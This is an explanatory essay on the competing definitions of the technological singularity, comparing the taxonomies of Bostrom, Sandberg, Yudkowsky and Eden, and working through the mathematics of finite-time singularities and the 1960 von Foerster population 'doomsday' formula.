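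Some definitions also combine the claims. An older version of LessWrong's page on the Singularity described a point when self-improving AI becomes dramatically smarter than people and the future becomes unpredictable, which combines the explosion with the event horizon. The "singularity hypothesis" that Thorstad criticises combines accelerating growth in machine intelligence, an explosion and a break in human history. It also holds that after the break, our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. Because that is a prediction about what follows the break, the hypothesis can't include the strong event horizon thesis.

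### Logical conflicts and differences of emphasis

Both logical contradictions come from the word "absolutely" in the strong event horizon thesis. The thesis even conflicts with its own core claim that the future will be weirder than most science fiction, since nobody could know this if they could know nothing about the future. Without "absolutely", both contradictions disappear. People can then consistently predict that a superintelligence will appear, and perhaps roughly when, without knowing what it will do.

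Smooth curves and the explosion would still conflict, but that disagreement is factual and depends on how much research speeds up as machines take over and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns it expects from further investment in intelligence, and say which assumptions the historical record would refute. People could then test Kurzweil's curve and a runaway as rival forecasts.

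Other disagreements are mostly about emphasis. Kurzweil treats acceleration as the main event and smarter machines as one of its results. Vinge called "verticality", Bostrom's term for progress so fast that its graph looks vertical, "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Both expect machines to surpass people and progress to become extremely fast, so they could agree on everything that happens and still disagree about which part to call the Singularity.

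## Attempts to list and classify the meanings

People who agree about the future can still disagree about which part of it to call the Singularity, so several writers have tried to list and classify the possible meanings. Their lists contain between three and seventeen meanings. Two of the earliest lists appeared in a 1998 discussion that the organiser had hoped to limit to a single meaning.

### Hanson's experiment

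Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered so much that nobody examined any one idea properly. He therefore chose Vinge's version and invited 34 people, including himself, to criticise it. Thirteen sent comments; Good, Minsky and Dyson were among those who did not. Vinge replied to all thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' mailing list.

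The discussion strayed from Vinge's concept anyway. The novelist Gregory Benford wrote about a small group that takes off and leaves everyone else behind, Sandberg about how quickly new technology spreads from rich to poor, and Yudkowsky about AI that rewrites itself. On 11 September Hanson reminded the list that he had asked only about Vinge's concept, "exactly to avoid this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky had accepted Vinge's idea as correct but complained that it was too abstract to check for flaws, and that a debate needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge. Hanson replied that he had wanted Vinge to supply one, but would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not backed up his vision with a coherent analysis.

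Five days later Vinge restated his two points, that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that it would make progress less understandable. He added that these points left completely open what the world would be like afterwards. Hanson conceded, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had wrongly assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention. Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come once there are superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but Hanson concluded that the opinions were not part of the concept and that Vinge would not defend them.

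Hanson had identified a real difficulty. He and Max More, another commenter, had criticised Vinge's views on speed, but Vinge could have abandoned those views and kept his concept.

On 18 September Yudkowsky posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it the Singularity appears to each man in the form that suits his profession, which was a fair description of what had happened. Vinge, a mathematician, sees models break down. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler sees complete control over matter, and Hanson, an economist, sees a rapid but knowable revolution like the earlier ones.

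### Two early sets of three

The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) later reprinted eight of the comments Hanson collected, along with Sandberg's survey *Models of Technological Singularity*. Two of the eight classify the meanings.

Bostrom observed that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, had used "the singularity" for at least three things:

- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
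- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman AI.
- **Unpredictability:** a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom thought that Vinge believed in all three, but he couldn't tell whether all three were part of Vinge's definition. If superhuman AI arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still predict a good deal about what followed, the definition would determine whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted it answered so that people would not talk past one another.

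He didn't give a clear answer. Later in the same comment, he imagines a world with mature nanotechnology, able to build almost anything molecule by molecule, but without superintelligence. He expects very fast progress but no singularity, because the design problems would be so large that most manufacturing would take several years to change over. He thinks a world with superintelligence but no nanotechnology might still have a singularity, because important things could change in a very short time. He seems to judge both cases by speed, which is closest to Verticality.

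The other comment is by Damien Broderick, who reports a different set of three from Sandberg:

- **Transcension:** people turn into something completely different and unknowable, by enhancing themselves or by moving their minds onto computers.
- **Inflexion Point:** progress follows a huge S-curve and begins to slow down.
- **Prediction Horizon, or the Wall:** after a certain date, the world is too strange for us to predict or understand much of it.

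Sandberg considered Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it is so overwhelming. He complained that many discussions stop once somebody says that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end an argument by appealing to the will of God. He also thought the idea made people feel helpless. Broderick distinguishes Transcension from the Prediction Horizon, to which the complaint also seems to apply. He explains that the world could become too strange for us to follow without anyone acquiring godlike powers.

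The two sets have only the limit of prediction in common. Verticality and the Inflexion Point both concern the speed of change, but Verticality is when progress becomes extremely fast and the Inflexion Point is when it starts to slow. Neither set includes a feedback loop.

Most people who divide the subject into three follow Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. Sandberg, however, says that Bostrom's comment first noted the three main groups and that Yudkowsky discussed them later. This is a fair account of the general outline, and Yudkowsky had probably read Bostrom's comment, since he was one of the other commenters. But Yudkowsky changed two of the three groups. He replaced Bostrom's Verticality with accelerating change, a process that might continue for centuries without ever reaching Verticality. He also replaced Bostrom's superintelligence category, which covers every route to superintelligence,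 with the intelligence explosion, which is one route.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

By 2010 Sandberg had a much longer list. He wrote that the term had acquired "an unfortunately large number of meanings" and that people often conflated things that might happen at the same time but need not. The table gives all nine meanings, with the people he names for each.

| | Meaning | Proponents | Main assumption |
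|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Kurzweil, Smart | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| B | Self-improving technology | Flake | Better technology makes it quicker to develop more |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter systems can make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Technology can create smarter-than-human intelligence |
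| E | Prediction horizon | Vinge | Present knowledge can't cope with very rapid change or with superhuman minds |
| F | Phase transition | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation |
| G | Complexity disaster | Sornette, West | Growing interconnection brings bigger payoffs but also instability, and ends in a crisis |
| H | Inflexion point | Extropian FAQ, Modis | Growth follows an S-curve, so acceleration gives way to slowing |
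| I | Infinite progress | Few, if any | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date |

The phase transition is the least familiar of these. Biological examples include the first many-celled organisms, which formed from cells that had lived separately. Hanson describes something similar in economic history. He found that three periods of roughly steady exponential growth fit estimates of world output over the last two million years, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. Sandberg points out that, on this account, humanity has already been through more than one singularity.

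Sandberg's examples of the complexity disaster include a model of city growth that the physicist Geoffrey West helped to develop. A city twice as large produces more than twice as much wealth and innovation, so growth speeds up until resources run short. The city then collapses unless an innovation lifts the limit. Each such innovation starts another round of growth from a larger size, and larger cities reach the next limit sooner, so the innovations have to come faster and faster.

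Infinite progress has one possible supporter, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory predicts an infinite amount of information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. Sandberg notes that even in this universe, the inhabitants would experience endless time before the end and would never reach it.

Several of these nine meanings are closely related. Self-improving technology is the usual explanation for accelerating change, and Sandberg lists Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns under both. The intelligence explosion is a process, and superintelligence is its expected product. He lists the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under one and its researcher Yudkowsky under the other.

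Sandberg uses a model he calls a linear takeover to show why it is still useful to separate the product from the process. In the model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Suppose machines gain one point a year on some scale, and all humans score between 95 and 105. Few people would notice machines going from 40 to 50, but when machines went from 95 to 105, they would overtake all of humanity in ten years, which would look like an explosion even though progress had not sped up.

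The prediction horizon can also have more than one cause. One model in Sandberg's survey, by Hamacher, is a market without superhuman minds, in which this year's price determines how much people produce, and that quantity determines next year's price. With some supply and demand curves the price settles down, but with others it becomes chaotic, so a tiny error in measuring it now grows exponentially. Nobody could then forecast the price far ahead, however simple the traders were. Sandberg's category therefore covers more than Yudkowsky's event horizon thesis, which depends on smarter minds.

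Sandberg also asks two questions that cut across the nine meanings. A singularity might be local, with one system or small group taking off, or global, with the whole economy changing. It might also be fast or slow, on the timescale of computers, of hardware development, of human lives or of history. (Vinge's division into hard and soft takeoffs addresses only the question of speed.)

Mitchell Porter had proposed a more thorough version of this in 1998. He suggested collecting every scenario, including those in which no singularity happens, and listing the questions on which they differ. Each question would become one axis of a grid, and each cell would be a possible combination of answers. An empty cell would represent a scenario that nobody had worked out. Vinge liked the idea and remarked that, for a science-fiction writer, nearly every cell would have stories in it.

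Classifying the meanings also helps show which evidence is relevant to each. Curves fitted to history assume that the singularity grows out of some large process already under way, so Sandberg thinks they probably can't support or refute either an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, suggests looking for more specific signs. One is feedback loops with increasing returns, which could be an early sign of accelerating change. Another is progress towards AI or brain simulations that people can copy cheaply, because his models suggest that extremely rapid growth would follow.

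### A template instead of a list

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the opening chapter of a book of essays with the same title, took a different approach. Their scheme, which Thorstad adopts, gives a singularity hypothesis three components:

1. It names a quantity.
2. It claims that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate.
3. It claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

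A template shows what an author has left out. Someone who says only that "progress" will accelerate, for example, has not specified the first component, the quantity. In the version Thorstad targets, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and after the discontinuity people might live on as digital copies or go extinct. In Kurzweil's version, the quantity could be computing power per dollar, and the outcome would be the irreversible transformation of human life.

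The second component depends on how growth is measured. Growth from 1 to 2 might count as equal to growth from 2 to 3, because the amount is the same, or to growth from 2 to 4, because the percentage is the same. Exponential growth accelerates by the first measure but not by the second, so even slow growth can qualify. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Thorstad says most authors have something faster than exponential growth in mind, but the template doesn't require it.

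The template also excludes a linear takeover from the singularity hypotheses because it involves no acceleration, even though it ends in superintelligence. The event horizon thesis does not clearly fit either, because a discontinuity in history is not the same as a limit on prediction. Farming, for example, transformed human history, but a sufficiently well-informed observer might have predicted much of this change.

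Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, narrows the definition to "Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence", where the superintelligence may be artificial or posthuman. Eden explains in a footnote that the earlier definition omitted superintelligence because the authors took it to be implied. Eden claims that the new definition fits every careful account of a singularity by mid-century. The claim is hard to test because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as careless. Ulam's sentence and Modis's S-curve don't meet the definition because neither requires superintelligence.

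The template did not end the confusion even within the book it introduced. David Wood, of the discussion group London Futurists, found in his review of the book that the contributors often spoke "right past each other". The book's blog, also called *Singularity Hypotheses*, reprints the review.

### Collections of wordings

Some lists do not classify the meanings. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Danaylov (2012) quotes sixteen people in rough date order and invites the reader to supply the seventeenth definition. The first entry dates from 1847, when R. Thornton, a magazine editor, worried about how a new calculating machine would affect schools. He wondered whether improved machines might learn to fix their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding.

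Thornton, Turing and Good didn't use the word "singularity", and the entry for Bostrom is a definition of superintelligence. The collection is therefore better evidence of how old some of these ideas are than of what the word has meant. Danaylov also repeats a doubtful wording of von Neumann's "alleged definition", as the moment when progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Those words are not in Ulam's sentence.

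A list of quotations can't show which ones conflict. In his entry, John Smart offers three alternatives (technology that develops by itself, exceeds human minds or improves itself almost instantly) and expects the other two to follow soon after the first. He also disagrees with people who think the result must be incomprehensible. Kevin Kelly describes a point at which the next five minutes will bring more change than the last million years. Smart and Kelly might be describing the same event or quite different ones. To compare authors, Danaylov uses Yudkowsky's three schools, and he places Vinge in two of them.

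Danaylov concludes from the variety of meanings that nobody really knows what the singularity is and that people use the term to show or hide their ignorance. This doesn't follow, because Good and Modis each had a fairly definite idea, even though their ideas differ.

### What the schemes sort by

A meaning of "singularity" can be about what causes the change, how growth behaves, what the world is like afterwards or what people can know about it. The table sorts each scheme's categories into these four groups, using the letters from Sandberg's list of nine.

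| Scheme | Cause | Shape of growth | Outcome | Limits of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | – | Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability |
| Sandberg, as reported in 1998 | – | Inflexion Point | Transcension | Prediction Horizon |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Intelligence explosion | Accelerating change | – | Event horizon |
| Sandberg, 2010 | B, C | A, H, I | D, F, G | E |
| Eden and colleagues, 2012 | – | Accelerated growth | Discontinuity | – |
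| Eden, 2016 | – | Acceleration | Discontinuity, superintelligence | – |

None of them sorts by one principle throughout, so their categories can overlap. A single event could be caused by an intelligence explosion, involve very fast growth, produce superintelligence and limit prediction, and Vinge's 1993 essay describes one much like that. Porter's grid would avoid the problem because it gives each question its own axis. Transpolitica also separates two of the questions, by defining the Singularity as an unprecedented discontinuity in human history and then naming its trigger, AI comprehensively more intelligent than people.

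Another way to avoid mixing principles is to classify by only one. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. The paper argues that a strong singularity implies every other kind, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold on the way. This holds for meanings that are thresholds on the same scale, such as superintelligence, but not for the inflexion point, which requires growth to slow down. The strong definition also settles which threshold to use, but hardly anybody expects machines to reach it.

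Few of the schemes account for who is observing. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) has separate sections on the singularity from the outside and from the inside. Vinge accepted in 1998 that somebody who became superhuman might see a horizon rather than a singularity, because a horizon moves with the traveller. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as great as the one from chimpanzee to human, and doubted that anyone who went through it would still be the same person. He pointed out that an embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved its horizon.

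### Premises and conclusions

Yudkowsky complained that the Extropians' FAQ gave a definition with no premises and no consequences. His complaint suggests a test for all these categories, which is that a meaning should come with reasons to expect what it describes and should have further consequences if true.

The intelligence explosion passes the test of having premises and a conclusion, because Good's argument supplies both. Accelerating change passes once self-improving technology is added as its explanation. The event horizon thesis also has premises, but its conclusion is mainly that other people's forecasts are worthless. The complexity disaster, though obscure, does well too. The premises of the city model are increasing returns and limited resources, and its conclusion is that crises will come at shorter and shorter intervals.

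The phase transition definition does worse because, as Sandberg says, it remains undefined until somebody describes in detail how the parts behave. Hanson's growth modes meet this requirement to some extent, since they give doubling times that people can check, but "a new form of organisation" could describe almost any large change. Kelly's five-minute definition fails outright because it gives no reason to expect so much change and doesn't indicate what kind of change it would be.

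Defining the singularity as superintelligence alone also fails the test, which suggests that the test works better for claims than for definitions. "The creation of superhuman AI" contains no argument, but it names an event clearly enough for people to argue about whether it will happen and what would follow. Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about the intelligence explosion while meaning much the same thing by it, which would be difficult if every definition had to include its own premises.

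The template that Eden and colleagues proposed has a gap, because somebody could name a quantity, predict accelerating growth and describe the resulting discontinuity without explaining why the growth should accelerate. Thorstad fills this gap by specifying that the intelligence of artificial agents grows through recursive self-improvement, which gives him an argument to criticise as well as a forecast.

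### The case for dropping the word

According to Sandberg, some critics think people should avoid the term altogether because it causes so much confusion. In 1998, the commenter Peter McCluskey wanted to rename the idea "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought the mathematical sound of "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect everything to change at once. Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness was the suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He rather liked "transcendence", though he noted its religious associations.

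A new name for the singularity would remove the suggestion of infinity but not the ambiguity. Sandberg used "transcension" for only one of his three meanings, so people who wanted to discuss growth curves or the limits of prediction would have had to broaden its meaning, as they did with "singularity". Several narrower terms would work better than one replacement.

Bostrom eventually largely stopped using the term "singularity". Sixteen years after separating three meanings of it, he published *Superintelligence*. In the first chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, he says that the book is not about "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric" of the singularity. He still discusses the intelligence explosion at length.

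Sandberg kept the term and listed its meanings. This helps readers of Vinge, Kurzweil and their critics more than avoiding the term would, since those writers all used it. In a new argument, "singularity" seems to add little once the author has said whether the subject is a growth curve, a superhuman mind or a limit on prediction.

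## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

Mathematicians and physicists had fairly exact meanings for "singularity" long before Ulam and Vinge borrowed the word. In mathematics it is a point where a function is undefined or not smooth. The usual example is 1/*x*, which is smooth everywhere except at *x* = 0. It equals 10 at *x* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *x* = 0.001, but has no value at 0.

A function can also be singular without becoming infinite. The value of 1 − √(1 − *t*) rises to 1 as *t* rises to 1, but the curve keeps getting steeper. Its slope is 5 at *t* = 0.99, 50 at *t* = 0.9999 and infinite at *t* = 1. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) describes a growth equation of this kind, where the population is still finite on the critical date but its growth rate is infinite. So Vinge (2005) had the mathematics right when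 he told a conference that nothing has to become infinite at a singularity.

Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity", has a narrower meaning in complex analysis, which studies functions of numbers with a real and an imaginary part. Mathematicians can easily resolve some singularities by assigning the function a value at the point where it has none. The function sin(*z*)/*z* approaches 1 as *z* approaches zero from any direction, so they give it the value 1 at zero. The size of 1/*z* grows without limit as *z* approaches zero from any direction, so they count infinity as a value and assign it there.

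Nothing like that works for e^(1/*z*), where ^ means "to the power of". The function is about 22,000 at *z* = 0.1 and grows without limit as *z* approaches zero from the positive side. From the negative side it shrinks towards zero, and is already down to about 0.00005 at *z* = −0.1. Along the imaginary axis, its value moves around a circle faster and faster. A point like this is called an essential singularity. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that, however close you stay to such a point, the function takes every possible value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

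If Ulam meant "essential singularity" in the technical sense, the term suits an unpredictable future, because you can infer almost nothing about the function's value from knowing that you are near the singularity. But "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and his sentence makes sense without the technical meaning.

### The centre of a black hole and its horizon

In 1983 Vinge used the image of the knotted space-time "at the center of a black hole", in a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the singularity is at that centre. The curvature of space-time becomes infinite there, so the theory's equations no longer describe anything.

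The event horizon is a boundary around the centre, and nothing that crosses it, including light, can get out again. For a non-rotating black hole with the mass of the Sun, its radius is about three kilometres. Somebody falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. Once inside, they could still see light from outside, but no message they sent would reach anyone there.

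Vinge's image therefore names the singularity, but the claim about prediction needs the horizon. That claim concerns what people on one side of a boundary can find out about the other side, whereas at the centre the theory fails for everybody, wherever they are. Yudkowsky's label, the event horizon thesis, uses the more suitable part of the black hole. (When Vinge said in 1998 that a horizon moves with the traveller, he was describing a sailor's horizon. A black hole's horizon doesn't retreat as you approach it.)

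Even the event horizon is an imperfect analogy for the strong claim that the future beyond superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable. It stops signals from getting out, but a physicist outside can still calculate the path of a probe that has fallen in, almost as far as the centre. Similarly, we receive no signals from the future but can predict parts of it because we know the rules. For the claim to hold, those rules would have to fail, as they do at a singularity.

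### Why an exponential curve has no singular point

Exponential growth never reaches a singularity. A quantity that grows continuously at 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century and 485 million times as large after a thousand years, but it is still finite on every date.

No part of the curve is special either. Every height doubles after one doubling time, so halving the vertical scale gives exactly the same picture. A reader commenting on *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton CITP blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, wrote that people mostly notice proportional changes, so an exponential curve looks the same from any point on it.

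This is why Modis could say that Kurzweil's curve has no knee. Suppose you plot 2% growth on a square graph that ends in year 200, and define the knee as the point where the curve's slope reaches 45 degrees. The knee is in year 131. If the square graph ends in year 400 instead, the same curve has its knee in year 296.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Sandberg discusses a simple equation that covers both exponential growth and growth that does reach infinity:

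*X*′ = *g* × *X*^φ

Here *X* is the quantity, for example the stock of knowledge, and *X*′ is how fast it is growing. The constant *g* sets the overall pace, and φ (phi) measures how much the existing stock helps to produce more. Doubling *X* doubles the speed of growth if φ is 1 and quadruples it if φ is 2. Every case in the table starts at *X* = 1, with *g* at 0.02 a year.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 | φ = 2 |
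|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 3.84 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 | infinite |
| 99 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 | – |
| 100 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite | – |

At φ = 1 the growth is exponential, and *X* doubles about every 35 years. At φ = 2 the growth is hyperbolic. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, and the total never exceeds 50 years. This is because 1/*X* falls by exactly 0.02 every year, so it goes from 1 to 0 in 50 years, and *X* is infinite when 1/*X* is zero. The solution is *X* = 50/(50 − *t*), which has the form of 1/*x* again, with the time remaining in place of *x*.

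For any φ above 1, the quantity becomes infinite after 1/(*g*(φ − 1)) years. With *g* at 2% a year, that takes 100 years for φ = 1.5 and 5,000 years for φ = 1.01.

After ten years, the largest figure in the table is only about 3% above the smallest. Somebody with ten years of slightly noisy data couldn't tell whether the quantity was heading for infinity in 50 years, in 100 years or never. More data would help, but some models would be almost impossible to tell apart with any historical record. For example, Sandberg describes a model, *X*′ = (1 + ln *X*) × *X*, in which *X* grows faster than exponentially but stays finite on every date, as in Kurzweil's model. If you square the logarithm, *X* reaches infinity in a finite time.

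### Steady doubling on a machine's clock

In a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky described a speed explosion that would make machines infinitely fast in four years. In his scenario, machines as capable as human researchers double their speed after every two years of their working time. Each doubling therefore takes half as much calendar time as the one before, and the total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

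The machines' productivity never improves by their own clock, on which every doubling takes two years. The calendar date comes from the change of clock. In machine time, speed grows in proportion to itself, which is the case φ = 1. A machine running at speed *s* also gets through *s* years of work in each calendar year, so on the calendar speed grows in proportion to *s* × *s*, and φ is 2. (If speed rises smoothly instead of in jumps, infinity arrives after about 2.9 years, because the machines benefit from each gain at once.)

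Yudkowsky made the same argument on the Extropians' mailing list that November. Hanson replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that a doubling would take two years of machine time. The second objection is more damaging, because if building a new generation of chips takes a year however fast the designers think, no doubling can take less than a year, and growth is exponential again.

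Physical limits would stop the series in any case. The forty-first doubling would have to take about 57 microseconds, in which light travels 17 kilometres. Even if manufacturing took no time, the designers, the factory and the new computers would all have to fit within that distance. But by then the machines would be a trillion times as fast as at the start. Chalmers thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect machines to approach whatever the limits are.

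Chalmers credits the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose model also includes money. In Sandberg's version, people spend a fixed sum each year on machine researchers, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the total number of researchers, human and machine. At the start, the price of computing halves every four years. If the budget initially buys as many machine researchers each year as there are human ones, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of that budget, it takes a little over 21 years.

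### The population formula of 1960

The best-known formula of this type describes the growth of the human population. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published it in *Science* on 4 November 1960, in a paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They calculated that the population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

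They started from a difference between people and most other organisms. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains the contrast with bacteria, which double every few hours in ideal conditions but can't invent anything. Von Foerster and colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, and used 24 historical estimates to find out how steeply. The answer was φ = 2.01, almost exactly the hyperbolic case in the table above. Their formula for the population in year *t* is:

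*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The formula puts world population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday, so the population always doubles in about half the time left. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that this meant a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The formula fitted the 24 estimates with a typical error of about 7%. The next table compares the formula with later figures for when the population reached each round number. The dates up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette, and the last two come from the United Nations.

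| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 2011 | 7 | 11.6 |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 |

The formula fit the distant past less well. Johansen and Sornette put the population two thousand years ago at about 300 million, three times the formula's figure.

Sandberg says that the population has not fitted the curve since 1970, whereas Shendruk says that the formula held until the 1990s. The dates differ because the growth rate fell below the formula before the total did. The growth rate peaked in 1970, at 2.1% a year, and then fell, although the formula required it to keep rising. Between 1987 and 1999 the population grew by about 1.5% a year, half as fast as the formula implied. But the total had been ahead of the formula, and it took more than twenty years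 of slower growth for the formula to catch up. In 1987, seventeen years after growth had begun to slow, the total alone still seemed to support the formula, and a paper in *Science*, listed on Stuart Umpleby's website, had the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The exact date was uncertain. The fit gave 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years, so Friday the 13th was the middle of a range from 2021 to 2032. Other combinations of date and exponent fit nearly as well. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online lesson about the formula, suggests trying a doomsday around 2100 with a slightly different exponent.

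### What the passing of the date shows

On 13 November 2026, the date for which the formula had given an infinite population, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The formula had given that number for 2004. It was bound to fail by 2026, since an infinite number of people can't exist, but it failed decades earlier and gradually, while the population was still far below any physical limit on how many people could fit on Earth.

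Von Foerster apparently didn't believe in the date either, as Time magazine reported in 1960. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth before a shortage of resources did. Von Foerster's paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population that would hold the average family to a little over two children. It also playfully runs the formula backwards, which puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Although the formula gives absurd results at both ends, it can still describe the centuries in between quite well.

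An economic model by Michael Kremer, described by Sandberg and by Johansen and Sornette, may explain why it did. More people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and for most of history more food meant more people. Together, these links make the population grow at a rate proportional to its square, so φ is 2. The model also predicts that while regions were cut off from one another, technology should have advanced faster in those with more people, which fits Eurasia's lead over the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

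The link from output to population broke because families became smaller as countries grew richer. In *1960*, an essay about the year when this singularity was "cancelled", Alexander (2019) suggests that AI could restore the loop, because money could then buy AI researchers directly, without the need for a larger population. If he is right, the failure of the 1960 formula is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, since it failed at a link that machines might not need. It is much stronger evidence against trusting a curve just because it has fitted the data for a long time.

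### Singularities as changes of regime

Johansen and Sornette returned to the question in 2001 with data on population, world output and stock markets. They found that all three had grown faster than exponentially, and they put the critical date at 2052, plus or minus ten years. In their view, a singularity in a formula is an idealisation of an abrupt change of regime, like a phase transition in physics, so they didn't expect any of the three to become infinite.

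One example is a coin spinning on a table. As it settles, it rattles faster and faster, and in the idealized equations it goes through infinitely many turns in a finite time. In reality, friction and air resistance dominate near the end, and the coin stops after finitely many turns, at about the time the equations give.

They interpreted the slowdown in population growth in the same way. Growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their critical date, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. They concluded that friction had begun to round off the singularity and that humanity might already be in the transition.

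This is a sensible way to read a formula that reaches infinity, but it makes the theory hard to test, because faster growth counts as the approach to the singularity and slower growth as the rounding-off. Their stock market forecast was easier to check. They expected the Dow Jones index to reach 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020, but it ended 2020 at about 30,600.

Their method also doesn't indicate what the new regime will be like. The scenarios at the end of their paper range from rich communities living behind fortifications to a society that values knowledge above material wealth, but none of them follows from the equations.

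### The objection that nothing can be infinite

In a 2018 post, Felten objected that a literal singularity requires a doubling time that shrinks to zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect this of machine intelligence, and he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially for long. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with the last point, arguing that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. He agreed that growth rates can't rise for ever, but thought the question was whether they had already hit their limit or could still reach 10% or 100% a year.

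Felten had argued only against growth that continues to infinity, but he begins his second post on the same CITP blog by saying that he has ruled out growth faster than exponential, which leaves exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis. A quantity can grow hyperbolically for centuries and then stop growing that way, as the human population did.

The objection would also count against ordinary exponential growth. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can only reach a volume of space that grows with the cube of time, so any growth that uses up matter must eventually become slower than exponential. At 2% a year, a quantity that started as a single atom would exceed all the matter in the observable universe in less than 10,000 years, but people don't take this as a reason to doubt that an economy can grow by 2% next year.

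Some economists have used the infinities to choose between models. Sandberg cites a paper that calls a theory of knowledge plausible only if knowledge is never infinite at a finite date in the future and never zero at a finite date in the past. Values of φ above 1 fail the first condition and values below 1 fail the second, so only exponential growth, where φ equals 1, meets both. Sandberg replies that a formula can fail near its infinity and still be accurate before then, a reply that also applies to Kurzweil's doubts about infinite information. He compares growth models to Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which both contain singularities that physicists treat as signs of where the theories stop applying.

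Growth can also be abrupt without reaching infinity. When φ = 2, *X* becomes infinite after 50 years. If we add a ceiling, so that growth slows to zero as *X* approaches a million, *X* reaches half a million about five hours after it would have become infinite. With a ceiling of 100, it reaches 50 after a little over 51 years. In both cases *X* stays finite, but people living through the last few years would still see an abrupt change.

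### What the word still contributes

Even if nothing has to become infinite, "singularity" can still mean that the formula describing growth breaks down at a definite time. An exponential formula never does. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains Kurzweil's use of the word by the point where a mathematical function, in this case the rate of progress, breaks down. That would suit Yudkowsky's halving series but not Kurzweil's own formula, which never breaks down. Chalmers uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion whether or not anything diverges, and says only that the name is "not altogether inappropriate".

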